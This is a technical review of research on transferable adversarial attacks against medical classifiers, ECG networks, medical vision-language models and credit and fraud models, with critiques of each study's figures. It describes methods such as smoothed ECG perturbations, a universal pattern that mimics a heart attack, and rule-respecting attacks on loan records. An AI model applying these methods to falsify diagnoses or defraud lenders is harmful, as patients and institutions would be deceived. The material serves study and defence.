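For each collection, they trained networks of two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, starting some from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. They then used FGSM and PGD to make adversarial images on some networks and tested them on others, without querying the target. The perturbation limit was about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, much smaller than the 10 or 16 common for photographs.

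The table gives the target model's AUC, which is the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUC of 0 means the model ranks every healthy image above every diseased one. The figures are averages over both attacks and both architectures, with the surrogate and target trained on the same patients.

| Surrogate and target | Eye | Chest | Tissue |
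|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target from random weights | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, both pretrained | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same architecture, both from random weights | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Different architectures, both pretrained | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different architectures, both from random weights | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

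Attacks on eye and chest images transferred much better between pretrained networks than between networks without pretraining. When two pretrained eye networks shared an architecture, the attack completely reversed the target's ranking. For tissue images, pretraining made transfer worse. Perturbations with shuffled pixels had almost no effect at this budget, so the damage in all three cases came from the calculated pattern.

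Attacks on the pretrained eye network worked better when the surrogate started from the same pretrained weights. When the surrogate had the same architecture but started from random weights, the target still had an AUC of 0.80 under attack.

Bortsova and colleagues suggest that pretraining brings the networks' decision boundaries closer together. Identical starting weights could explain this for two networks of the same architecture. But pretraining also helped attacks transfer between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, whose different architectures prevent them from sharing starting weights. They therefore think that the networks also keep some features learned from photographs. They point out that transfer increased most where pretraining had improved the network most. On unaltered images, pretraining raised the AUC by 0.08 for eyes, by 0.03 for chests and not at all for tissue.

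This fits the idea that attacks transfer between models that use the same features, although three collections are very few for a correlation. The tissue result is also less firm than it looks, because when the researchers trained the targets on a tenth of the data, attacks between pretrained tissue networks were slightly more effective than attacks between randomly initialized ones.

### Data that the attacker does not have

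Most earlier studies of medical images trained the surrogate and the target on the same pictures. Bortsova and colleagues split each collection in half by patient to test an attacker who has only similar data from other people. Both networks started from random weights in these tests. With a surrogate of the same architecture, the attack cut the eye network's AUC from 0.86 to 0.44 when the surrogate was trained on the same patients and to 0.56 when it was trained on different ones. When the surrogate had only half as many of those different patients to train on, the AUC fell only to 0.75. When its architecture was also different, the attack lost most of its effect, lowering the AUC only to 0.80.

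A hospital that trains on its own private scans is therefore harder to attack, but shared pretraining can cancel much of this advantage. In another test, the researchers trained networks on about 3,900 eye images and attacked them with surrogates trained on about 39,000 images from other patients. The pretrained target's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same pretraining and architecture, and to 0.45 when the architecture was different. The AUC of the target trained from random weights barely changed, from 0.61 to 0.60.

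Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers of security-critical systems consider avoiding ImageNet pretraining, standard architectures and public data, provided that performance does not suffer much. The small eye networks show how much performance can suffer without pretraining. The network that was not pretrained resisted the attack, but even before the attack it did little better than guessing, so few hospitals would want to use it.

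The study also qualifies a claim that medical models are easier to attack than models of ordinary photographs. That claim came from white-box tests, in which tiny perturbations were enough to fool the models. In the transfer tests, the perturbations became visible before they reached their full effect, and on chest X-rays they were already faintly visible at the budget used in the table. But the researchers judged visibility by eye and with a similarity measure, and they say a blinded study with medical experts would be better.

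### Models that describe scans in words

A vision-language model answers questions about a picture in text, so a doctor can ask it what a scan shows. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) attacked six such models through surrogates. InternVL and Qwen2.5-VL are general models with public weights, BioMedLlama-Vision and MedVLM-R1 are specialised for medicine, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are commercial models that newer versions have since overtaken. The surrogates were four versions of CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions as points in one space, with matching pairs close together.

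GPT-4 first writes a false diagnosis that would be plausible for the type of scan. The researchers put this text on a blank picture and optimise the result to serve as a target. A second program marks the part of the scan that matters for the diagnosis, and the researchers choose ten square patches outside it. Over 300 steps, they change the pixels in those patches by up to 16 out of 255, so that the CLIP models represent the scan similarly to the target picture. An extra term in the loss draws attention away from the diseased area and towards the altered patches. Without this term, the attack's score on Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.74 to 0.55.

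That score comes from GPT-4, which compared each model's answers before and after the attack and rated how far the diagnosis had moved. An attack scored high if it changed the finding plausibly and low if it made the model mistake an X-ray for another kind of scan. Over 1,000 images, the average was 0.79 for InternVL, 0.75 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.68 for BioMedLlama-Vision. The other three models were more resistant, with chest X-ray scores of 0.46 for GPT-5, 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.38 for MedVLM-R1.

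The judge rates degrees of change, so a score of 0.46 does not mean that GPT-5 gave a wrong diagnosis for 46% of the patients. Individual answers could still be seriously wrong. In one example, a model that had first reported a possible brain tumour described the altered scan as normal.

Three medical interns, supervised by a senior doctor, also rated 30 altered images of each type on five-point scales. The attack averaged 3.94 for harm done by the text, where 3 means mildly misleading and 5 means likely to cause a serious diagnostic error. It averaged 3.5 for image quality, where 3 means the changes are noticeable but the image is still readable and 5 means indistinguishable from the original. Ghosh and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible, but the interns' ratings don't support this. The attack did preserve the images better than two rival methods, which averaged 3.1 and 1.5.

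This experiment comes closer than the earlier ones to transferring an attack from everyday pictures to medicine, because CLIP was trained mainly on pictures and captions from the web. The attacker needs only the scan and some public models, not the target's weights or a surrogate medical classifier. The perturbation is still specific to that scan, and the method works less well on pathology slides, which have little background to alter.

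### Why noise shows on a heart recording

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's voltage over time, and doctors read it as a line. Noise is harder to hide in this line than in a photograph. Projected gradient descent (PGD) can raise one value and lower the next. Viewers don't notice such slight differences between neighboring pixels in a photograph, but on an ECG they appear as small steps with square corners, which a heart does not produce.

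Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, solved this by smoothing the perturbation. They attacked a network that sorts recordings from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms and noise. The network had been among the winners of a 2017 public competition and was right about 88% of the time.

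Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation would remove much of its effect. If the changes alternate between +10 and −10, for example, an average over five neighbours leaves only +2 or −2. Han and colleagues therefore included the smoothing in the calculation:

x′ = x + (θ∗K₁ + θ∗K₂ + θ∗K₃ + θ∗K₄ + θ∗K₅) / 5

In this formula, x is the original recording, and θ is a list of adjustable numbers, one for each moment. Each K is a set of weights for averaging a value with its neighbours, and ∗ means applying those weights along the whole list. The narrowest average covers 5 values and the widest 19. The attacker follows the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, which favours changes that still fool the network after smoothing.

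The smoothed attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings it had originally classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and judged, on average, that 98.6% of the pairs belonged to the same class. The specialists also tried to pick out the altered recording from each of 100 pairs. They succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary PGD and 62% with the smoothed attack. Guessing would give 50%.

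In a separate test in *ECGadv* (2019), cardiologists also gave every altered trace the same label as its original. Later studies of defences, such as *Decorrelative Network Architecture for Robust Electrocardiogram Classification* (2022), test against both the smoothed attack and PGD.

Han and colleagues had access to the network's weights and changed stored recordings. They acknowledged that a hacker would find it difficult to do the same with data from a real device, according to *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (Medical Xpress, 2020). *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* (Ono, 2021) instead describes an attack that uses a signal generator to inject the perturbation into the sensor's readings, beat by beat. The attacker does not need to break into the stored file but has to get hardware close to the patient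 or the sensor.

### A universal pattern that imitates a heart attack

Research on transfer between ECG models is more recent. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) looked for one pattern that would work on any patient's recording. They found that a pattern of at most 10 microvolts, a usual limit for invisible noise, was too weak because heartbeats differ so much between people. They instead allowed 100 to 200 microvolts, or one to two small squares on standard ECG paper, and required the pattern to be smooth and change slowly, like a real heart signal.

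The pattern changed 82% of the answers from the network the researchers used to compute it. It changed 58% on a ResNet trained for the same task and 31% on a network that combines convolutions with a transformer. On two other collections of recordings, the rates were 29% and 35%. For comparison, the researchers computed an ordinary universal perturbation and smoothed it afterwards. This perturbation changed only 17% of the ResNet's answers, but it did slightly better than the first pattern on the combined network and came within five percentage points of it in the other three tests. Smoothing during the calculation therefore made a large difference in only one of the five tests.

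Of the successful attacks, 90% made the network report a heart attack. The pattern raises the ST segment, the part of the trace just after the main spike, and doctors use such a rise to recognise a heart attack. Jia and Liao did not target a particular diagnosis, but they wanted changes that would fool a cardiologist as well as the network. They report that cardiologists found changes of this size plausible, but give no figures.

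An adversarial example is supposed to leave the correct answer unchanged. If the altered trace shows a raised ST segment, a network that reports a heart attack has read it correctly, even though the recording is false. This is closer to fabrication than to evasion. Such an attack doesn't depend on a quirk of the network, which may be why it transfers to another model.

Defences differ in the attacks they cover. Jia and Liao found that a network trained on PGD examples resisted the heart-attack pattern 90% of the time, while a network trained on that pattern resisted PGD only 3% of the time. Training on both kinds of example kept the 90% resistance to the pattern, with 71% accuracy on unaltered recordings. In another paper, *CPR*, Jia and Liao (2025) write that adversarial training takes a great deal of computation, and that randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each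 recording, may be too slow for monitoring a patient in real time.

### Who would want to change a diagnosis

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, argue that financial incentives make health care a likely setting for adversarial attacks. In the United States, doctors and hospitals earn more when an insurer approves a claim, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to check claims. Many providers already adapt what they submit. Some commit fraud by billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed, while others stay within the rules. For example, the Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors on its website not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse. It recommended instead listing the diseases that make up the syndrome, such as high blood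 pressure.

The incentive to deceive a medical classifier is real, but a fraudster may not need adversarial noise to do it. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier finds signs of cancer in a photograph of it. They concede that a fraudster would at first send a picture of another patient's mole. The fraudster would have a reason to alter the pixels only if the insurer began to check that pictures came from the right patient. They wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care.

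Bortsova and colleagues, by contrast, consider adversarial noise more likely than edited images, because adding or removing signs of disease realistically is difficult and the software for it needs a lot of training data. That was a fair point about editing in 2020, but it does not apply to swapping in another patient's image. A genuine picture of someone else's melanoma convinces a human reviewer as well as a classifier, and requires no surrogate model. Swapping seems the easier fraud for someone inside a clinic, wherever the checks allow it.

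As a defence, Finlayson and colleagues propose storing a hash, or "fingerprint", of each image at the moment of capture. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and altering the file changes the code. This would expose adversarial noise and other edits made after capture. It would not expose a swapped picture unless the system also tied the hash to the patient. It also would not catch changes made before capture, such as the injected heart signal that Ono describes, or a camera angle that happens to mislead the classifier.

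In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) objects that such controls would also stop doctors from correcting the machine. He compares an attack with a workaround, in which a doctor adjusts the input because the system has wrongly refused a patient's treatment. Both deliberately change the input to get a desired answer, and when the diagnosis is uncertain nobody can tell them apart from the data alone. He adds that insurers have their own incentives to refuse valid claims. The objection seems stronger for notes and billing codes than for images, because a doctor who disagrees with a classifier can rarely help the patient by changing pixels.

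Billing codes are also where the method would have to change most. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an attacker could automate the search for combinations of codes that bring the highest payment or the fewest refusals. As with merchant codes, the attacker has to add, drop or replace whole codes, and the patient's other records limit which codes will be accepted.

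## Which changes to a financial record are possible

A loan application has a few dozen fields, and the applicant can change only some of them. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, use the term "mutable features" for the fields that an attacker can change directly. A feasible change alters only these fields and leaves the record valid under the rules of its domain, so the bank's software accepts it and passes it to the model. These restrictions don't apply to photographs, where an attacker can change any pixel and the file is still a picture.

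### Why an image budget does not fit a record

A budget of 16 means the same thing for every pixel, but in a loan record it could mean 16 dollars of income, 16 months of repayments or 16 years of the applicant's age. Researchers usually divide each field by its standard deviation, so that a budget of 0.1 allows a change of a tenth of the field's usual spread. This puts the fields on one scale, but an attack can still produce impossible records.

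A budget that limits the change to each number suits financial records poorly, partly because some fields are categories. A model typically receives a card's brand as a row of zeros with a single 1, such as (1, 0) for Visa and (0, 1) for Mastercard. A budget of 0.1 allows an attack to turn the Visa card into (0.9, 0.1), which matches no real card. It forbids switching to a Mastercard, which changes both numbers by 1, ten times the budget, although a thief with two stolen cards could make that switch at no cost.

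The other reasons a change may be impossible are that the lender controls the field or that the new value would contradict other fields. Simonetto and colleagues locked 19 fields in records from Lending Club, an American online lender, because the company controls them. They also wrote ten rules that link fields. For example, a borrower cannot have more open accounts than accounts in total, and the monthly instalment follows from the loan amount, the interest rate and the term.

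*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) points out that an attacker can unknowingly break the rules that keep fields consistent, because the lender calculates some fields itself. If the lender's checks find a contradiction between fields, the system rejects the application before the model scores it.

Published attacks differ in how many of these rules they follow. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found approaches ranging from simple assumptions to detailed models of the domain. It cites one study in which up to 99% of the records produced by generative models broke the rules. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, enforced some of the rules by keeping each field within its range and locking some categories. With a budget of 0.05, FGSM lowered a credit model's AUC from 0.735 to 0.658.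 But the paper describes no check on the arithmetic between fields, so some of the altered applications may contain inconsistent figures.

### When nobody looks at the record

In attacks on images, the perturbation budget approximates how much an attacker can change without a person noticing. Most payments go through without human review, so researchers need another reason to limit the attacker's changes.

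One limit on changes to a financial record is that a person may review it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019) describes a customer who alters a loan application but must keep it credible to an expert. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a distance measure that gives more weight to changes in the fields a reviewer would probably check. They tested it on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applications with 20 fields each, assuming that reviewers check ten of the fields and that applicants cannot alter four.

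Three attacks designed for images at first failed on all 82 risky applications that the model had caught, because they stopped once the estimated risk fell below 0.5, while the model refused any application above 0.192. With the right threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time, but 87% of the values one of them produced were impossible, such as fractions in yes-or-no fields. Rounding each value to a permitted one during the attack removed these errors without lowering the success rate. Using the new distance then cut the number of altered values in the checked fields from 592 to 214 for one attack, and by less for the other two.

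In one case, the attack needed only one change. Changing the applicant's checking account status from a balance of under 200 marks to "no checking account" lowered the estimated risk from 0.275 to 0.127. Cartella and colleagues counted this field as one that the applicant can edit. A bank that holds the account would know it exists, so the result depends heavily on which fields the applicant is assumed to control.

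Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, drop invisibility altogether. A thief who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 has made an obvious change, but if the detector misses it, the fraud is worth ten times as much. They propose to limit the attacker by money instead:

profit = gain from the altered record − cost of altering it

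The attacker goes ahead only if the profit reaches a chosen minimum. Costs suit records better than distances do, because changing a category can have a cost, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it.

The attack was tested on IEEE-CIS, a public collection of about 590,000 online payments. The attacker could change only the card type, the email domain and the device, each at an estimated price. At each step, the attack made the change that moved the model's score the most per dollar. It fooled three models 45% of the time on average with a budget of $10 per payment, and 68% of the time with no limit. The average profit ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. These profit figures depend on the estimated prices and assume that a payment goes through once the model approves it.

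### One loan, one step of the attack

The instalment rule shows how arithmetic gets in the way. A loan of amount L at a monthly interest rate r over T months has the instalment

I = L × r(1 + r)ᵀ / ((1 + r)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of about 332.14. Suppose the model scores smaller loans as safer and the attack lowers the amount to 9,000. The instalment must then fall to about 298.93. If the application still lists 332.14, it is inconsistent, and a one-line check would detect this.

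Ordinary PGD does not enforce such rules. When Simonetto and colleagues ran it in 2021 against a neural network trained on Lending Club data, it changed the network's prediction for 22% of the loans, but none of the altered records was valid. They then gave the altered records to a mathematical solver, which looked for the nearest valid record within the allowed amount of change. The solver seldom found one, and the few it found no longer changed the network's prediction.

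The attack therefore has to repair the record after every step, using masking and projection. Masking cancels any change to a field the attacker does not control, and projection restores the rules that link the remaining fields. The table shows how one step changes an invented application.

| Field | Before | Change the gradient suggests | After masking | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 10,000 | −1,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
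| Monthly instalment | 332.14 | +20 | 332.14 | 298.93 |
| Score from a credit bureau | 680 | +15 | 680 | 680 |

The change to the amount stays because the borrower chooses the amount. The mask cancels the other two changes because the borrower can't enter those values. If any field has moved further than the budget permits, the attack pulls it back to the limit. Projection then replaces the instalment with the formula's value for a loan of 9,000. The attacker computes the next gradient at this valid record and repeats the sequence, often ten times.

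Even so, the gradient is computed as if the amount and the instalment were independent, so the repair can undo part of what a step has gained. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reduces this problem with CAPGD, a version of PGD that subtracts a penalty from the loss for every broken rule, so steps that break a rule gain less. For the loan above, an instalment of 332.14 with an amount of 9,000 would incur a penalty of 33.21, the difference between that instalment and the correct one for 9,000, before any rescaling. CAPGD also halves its step size when progress stalls, and starts once from the original record and once from a random point near it.

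On Lending Club data, five neural networks correctly recognised between 66% and 70% of the loans that a lender should refuse. Under CAPGD this fell to 0.2% for the weakest network and 55.5% for the strongest. Leaving out the repair after each step made the attack less effective on all five, and one network kept 30% of its correct answers instead of 6%. CAPGD changed no answers on a set of network-traffic records with 360 rules, but a slower method succeeded against three of the five networks on that data. This method uses no gradient. It breeds thousands of altered records and keeps those that do best at fooling the model, obeying the rules and staying near the original. Researchers have since used both methods against models pretrained on many tables, as in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025).

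### Filtering afterwards or obeying the rules throughout

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much the handling of the rules matters for fraud and credit models. They used four public datasets:

- 284,807 European card payments, of which 0.17% are frauds, with nearly all fields anonymised
- the 590,540 online payments of IEEE-CIS, of which 3.5% are frauds
- 1,340,968 Lending Club loans, of which 20% ended in default
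- 1,296,675 simulated card payments from a program called Sparkov, of which 0.6% are frauds

They drew a tenth of the records from each and kept a fifth of those for testing. They trained a neural network, a set of decision trees built with the program XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages these two with a logistic regression. All the results below are averages over three runs.

The evaluation used three protocols. The first runs the attack without any rules. The second takes the altered records from the first and discards the invalid ones. The third builds the rules into the attack, either by projection alone or by projection with a mask. The perturbation budget was 0.1 on the rescaled fields in all three. The table gives the number of valid records that changed the neural network's answer.

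| Data | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Projection in the attack | Projection and mask in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

An attacker who follows the rules for valid records from the start can change the Lending Club model's output for about a tenth of the roughly 26,800 loans in the test. If invalid records are only discarded after the attack, the model appears almost immune. A low count after filtering can simply mean that the attack produced few valid records.

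The gap between 3.7 and 2,832.3 partly reflects the choice of baseline. Zeng and colleagues describe the attack in their first two protocols as unmodified CAPGD, but the original CAPGD already has penalties and a repair step. They must have left these out, since hardly any of the attack's records were valid. The lesson is also not new, because ordinary PGD had produced no valid successes on Lending Club loans in 2021. FraudBench adds separate measurements of projection and masking. Its counts include any change in the model's answer, so some may be good borrowers whom the attack made look risky, which no applicant would want.

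### Why the mask helps one attack and stops another

It seems odd that more attacks succeed when the attacker can change fewer fields. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model relies on fields that the attacker can change. That explains the IEEE-CIS result, but the Lending Club count needs further explanation.

Zeng and colleagues report what share of the changed answers came from valid records, so the total number of changed answers can be calculated. On Lending Club data, projection alone changed about 2,829 answers, 73% of them with valid records. Adding the mask changed 2,832, all with valid records. The mask therefore raised the number of valid successes without making the model easier to fool. It did this by keeping the attack away from fields that it would otherwise have made contradictory. The projection repairs the instalment, but Zeng and colleagues describe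 no repair for rules such as the one about open and total accounts. If the mask locks those two fields, as it should for data from a credit bureau, the attack can no longer break that rule. Changing the amount, the income and the other fields left to the borrower was enough to fool the network.

On IEEE-CIS, projection alone changed about 198 of the network's answers, a little under half of them with valid records. With the mask added, every changed answer came from a valid record, but there were only about four, because the network relies mainly on fields that a customer cannot change.

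However, the figure of 4.3 is not good evidence that payment systems are safe. With a budget of 0.1, the entry for the current card type can fall only from 1 to 0.9, and the others can rise only to 0.1. Projection then sets the largest entry, which is always the one for the original card type, back to 1. Under the paper's formulas, the attacker can therefore never switch to another card type or device. In the work of Kireev and colleagues, attackers could switch both on payments from the same dataset, and they fooled one neural network nearly every time. The two results are not directly comparable because the models and the selection of fields differ, but using a budget taken from image attacks could explain much of the gap.

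Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their budget does not represent an attacker's costs. They also report no results for decision trees alone under the third protocol, although many banks use them. They attacked the trees with a method that tries random changes and uses the model's score as feedback, with no built-in rules. It changed about 290 of the trees' answers on Lending Club data, compared with about 2,800 of the neural network's. Most of the altered records were invalid, so it is unclear how well the trees would resist an attacker who follows the rules.

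The choice of protocol can change which model looks best. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network resisted the random attack best and the trees worst, but discarding the invalid records reversed the order. The reversal is weaker evidence than it appears, because the neural network's score after filtering was practically the same as with no attack. The second ranking therefore mostly reflects which model was better to begin with. TabularBench gives stronger evidence, from more than 200 neural models. Among those with ordinary training, resistance to attacks that ignore the rules did not predict resistance to attacks that follow them.

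### Training against the attack and clipping extreme values

Zeng and colleagues also tested two defences against the attack with projection and mask. They measured the results with PR-AUC, which summarises how well a model ranks frauds or defaults above other records. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of frauds or defaults in the data, which is 0.20 for Lending Club.

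| Data | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Adversarial training brought the Lending Club model from worse than random back to its normal performance. Clipping, which moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit, had no effect on the Lending Club data and made results worse on the other two datasets. It was unlikely to work because an attack that moves each field by a tenth of a standard deviation seldom pushes a value past the limit. Clipping also removes genuine extreme values, which may be useful signs of fraud.

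Adversarial training does not always work this well. In TabularBench, which tested networks on Lending Club loans, it raised one network's accuracy under attack from 8% to 70% and another's from 0% to 63%, but a third reached only 10%. The remaining two became much worse even without an attack, and one of them no longer recognised any bad loans.

### A credit-card attack with a step of 2.2

In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report an apparently easy success for the image method. They trained a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, on the same European card payments as FraudBench. Its recall, the share of frauds it caught, was 0.92. Applying FGSM with a budget of 2.2 to the frauds it had caught reduced recall to 0.56.

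To protect customers, the publishers of the data replaced every original field except the time and the amount with 28 components, each a weighted sum of fields that they did not disclose. Fok and colleagues call the perturbations subtle, but the spreads of the components in the public data suggest that they are not.

| Input | Standard deviation | A change of 2.2, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
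| Component 1 | 1.96 | 1.1 |
| Component 10 | 1.09 | 2.0 |
| Component 20 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| Component 28 | 0.33 | 6.7 |
| Amount | about 250 | 0.009 |
| Time, in seconds | about 47,500 | 0.00005 |

The spreads fall steadily from the first component to the last, so the attack moved every component by more than one standard deviation and the last by nearly seven. Together, the changes have a length of about 15.6 standard deviations, while a typical payment lies about 5.3 from the average one. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) found a similar tendency on other data, where FGSM and PGD altered fields with narrow spreads more than two of the other attacks tested did. With FraudBench's budget of a tenth of a standard deviation, the attack on the neural network changed no answers on these card payments, but this is weak evidence because the test sample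 had only about ten frauds.

In Fok and colleagues' example, the payment drops from 19.73 to 17.53 and happens 2.2 seconds later. They take these small differences as a sign that the attack targets the abstract components rather than the raw details of the payment. But FGSM changes every input by the same 2.2, which is small for the amount and the time only because they left those two inputs in their original units.

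A cardholder could easily pay 2.20 less or wait two seconds, but these changes matter little. To change the 28 components, the cardholder would have to alter the undisclosed fields used to calculate them in exactly the right combination, without knowing the fields or their weights. Some of those fields may come from the account's history or the bank's own calculations. Outsiders cannot check whether any real payment would produce the altered values, so the study does not establish that the change is feasible.

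### Why recall stopped falling at 0.56

Fok and colleagues found that budgets above 2.2 did not lower recall any further. This should not happen with a logistic regression. FGSM lowers the model's weighted sum in proportion to the budget ε, so a large enough budget should make the model classify every fraud as legitimate. Fok and colleagues suggest that large changes may make a payment unrealistic, or carry it past the decision boundary in a way that no longer matters. Neither would stop a linear model's recall from falling, because a payment that has crossed the boundary in this direction stays on the other side as the budget grows.

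A more likely cause is that the gradient vanished, though this is only an inference. When the model gives a fraud the probability p, the gradient of the loss is −(1 − p) × w, where w is the model's weights. If the model's score is above about 17 or 37, depending on how many digits the software keeps, the computer rounds p to exactly 1. The gradient and its sign are then zero, so FGSM leaves the payment unchanged, whatever the budget. Anyone with the altered records could test this by checking whether the frauds the model still caught had changed at all.

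If the inference is right, the study underestimates how easily an attacker with full knowledge of this model could break it in theory. The attacker could reduce recall to zero without a gradient, by moving each input against the sign of its weight.

### What the 94% transfer rate counts

Fok and colleagues then tried the altered payments on a random forest trained on the same data. It misclassified 34 of the 36 that had already fooled the logistic regression, a reported transfer rate of 94%.

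The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of the rest. The table of the forest's results before the attack shows 96 frauds, all caught, and five false alarms. But the reported precision of 1.00 and recall of 0.95 imply no false alarms and five missed frauds. If the table's axes are swapped, the test set has 101 frauds and the other numbers agree. The logistic regression caught 93 of them before the attack and 57 afterwards, a drop of exactly 36.

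Someone who submitted all 93 altered payments would therefore have had 34 known successes against the forest, or 37%. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers did not try 57 of the payments on the forest. It could be slightly lower, because the 34 may include frauds that the forest missed even without the alterations. The surrogate was also trained on the target's own training data, which a fraudster would rarely have.

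## Attacks on credit, fraud and trading models through a surrogate

Researchers have tested surrogate attacks against models that process a client's purchases in order, bank systems that compare each payment with earlier ones, and programs that trade shares. Fewer of these attacks succeed when the surrogate has less in common with the target, though there are exceptions.

### Moving a purchase to the nearest merchant code

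Fursov and colleagues apply FGSM to the embeddings of merchant codes. As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose grocery stores lie at (0.2, 0.5), pharmacies at (0.3, 0.1) and jewellers at (0.9, 0.7). The attacker wants to alter a grocery purchase, where the gradient of the loss is (2, −0.5). Moving each coordinate by 0.3, following the signs of the gradient, leads to (0.5, 0.2). No merchant code lies at that point, so the attack picks the nearest code. Pharmacies are 0.22 away, grocery stores 0.42 and jewellers 0.64, so the grocery purchase becomes a pharmacy purchase.

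Moving to a real code can weaken the attack. If the loss rose in a straight line, the step to (0.5, 0.2) would raise it by 0.75, but the move to the pharmacy raises it by only 0.4. With a step of 0.1, the nearest code would still be the grocery store, so nothing would change. This problem is rare with pixels because their possible values are so close together.

To append purchases, the attack adds random ones to the end of the history, then runs the same procedure on only those. It draws the amounts at random, within an overall limit. Fursov and colleagues also tried a method without gradients, in which a language model trained on purchase histories generates plausible merchant codes and the attacker keeps whichever misleads the surrogate most.

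### How many answers changed

The data came from three financial institutions. The models predicted a client's age group (in two of the four datasets), whether a client would leave the bank, and whether a client would default on a loan. None of the models was trained to detect fraud. The researchers trained each target model on 65% of the data and the surrogate on the other 35%.

The table gives the results for the default model, whose accuracy was 0.86. Both the surrogate and the target were recurrent networks, which read a history one purchase at a time. The histories averaged 268 purchases.

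| Attack | Purchases changed or added | Score, target's weights known | Score, through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, replacing purchases | 8.4 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| FGSM, appending purchases | 6 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Language model, replacing purchases | 5.7 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Language model, appending purchases | 6 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The paper describes the score as the share of clients whom the model still classifies correctly, but its formula counts the answers that stay the same, right or wrong. The results fit the formula better than the description. In one test, a model with a normal accuracy of 0.67 scored 0.82 under attack, and an attack is unlikely to have made the model that much more accurate.

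A harmless attack would therefore score 1, not 0.86. Replacing purchases changed 98% of the predictions when the attacker knew the weights and 33% through a surrogate. Appending purchases changed 86% with known weights and 56% through a surrogate. Appended purchases may transfer better because, as Fursov and colleagues suggest, recurrent networks depend more on the end of a purchase history.

A borrower attacking the default model benefits only when its answer changes from "will default" to "will repay", but the score counts changes in both directions. The model was right for 86% of clients, so an attack that changed 98% of its answers must have corrected some of its mistakes.

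When Fursov and colleagues attacked models through a surrogate, three of the 23 combinations of attack and dataset changed at least 80% of the answers, and only one of those did so with two purchases. These results do not support their claim that changing no more than two purchases on average fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI by Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), repeats the claim without this qualification.

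The success rates are also a poor measure of how much an attack changes the model's output. On the first age dataset, attacks through a surrogate changed about half the answers but lowered the model's confidence by only 4 to 9 percentage points on average. Many clients must have been close to the boundary between two age groups, where randomly chosen purchases might also have changed the answer. The published success rates include no comparison with random purchases.

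In another test, the surrogate was a convolutional network and the target a recurrent one. The difference in architecture protected some models much more than others. On the second age dataset, four of the five attacks changed only about a fifth of the answers, compared with 71% to 81% when both networks were recurrent. The fifth attack, which used FGSM and rejected codes that a language model rated as implausible, still changed 62%. On the first age dataset, the attacks worked at least as well as they had between two recurrent networks.

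### Why appended purchases are easy to detect

As a defence, Fursov and colleagues trained a second network to tell altered histories from genuine ones. Half of its test examples were altered, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Its accuracy was above 0.96 on all four datasets when purchases had been appended, but replaced purchases were sometimes much harder to detect. On the first age dataset, the detector did no better than guessing against either FGSM or the language model.

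The purchases FGSM appends are probably easy to detect because they reuse the same few merchant codes. On the first age dataset, FGSM used only 8% of the available codes, and 11% of the purchases it added had a code already in the client's history. The language model's purchases were more varied, and 58% of their codes were already in the history, but the detector caught those too.

A bank could not expect results quite this good, because the detector was trained on examples of the attacks it was tested on. Almost all of a bank's client histories are also genuine, so wrongly flagging 1% of them would give a bank with 300,000 clients about 3,000 false alarms.

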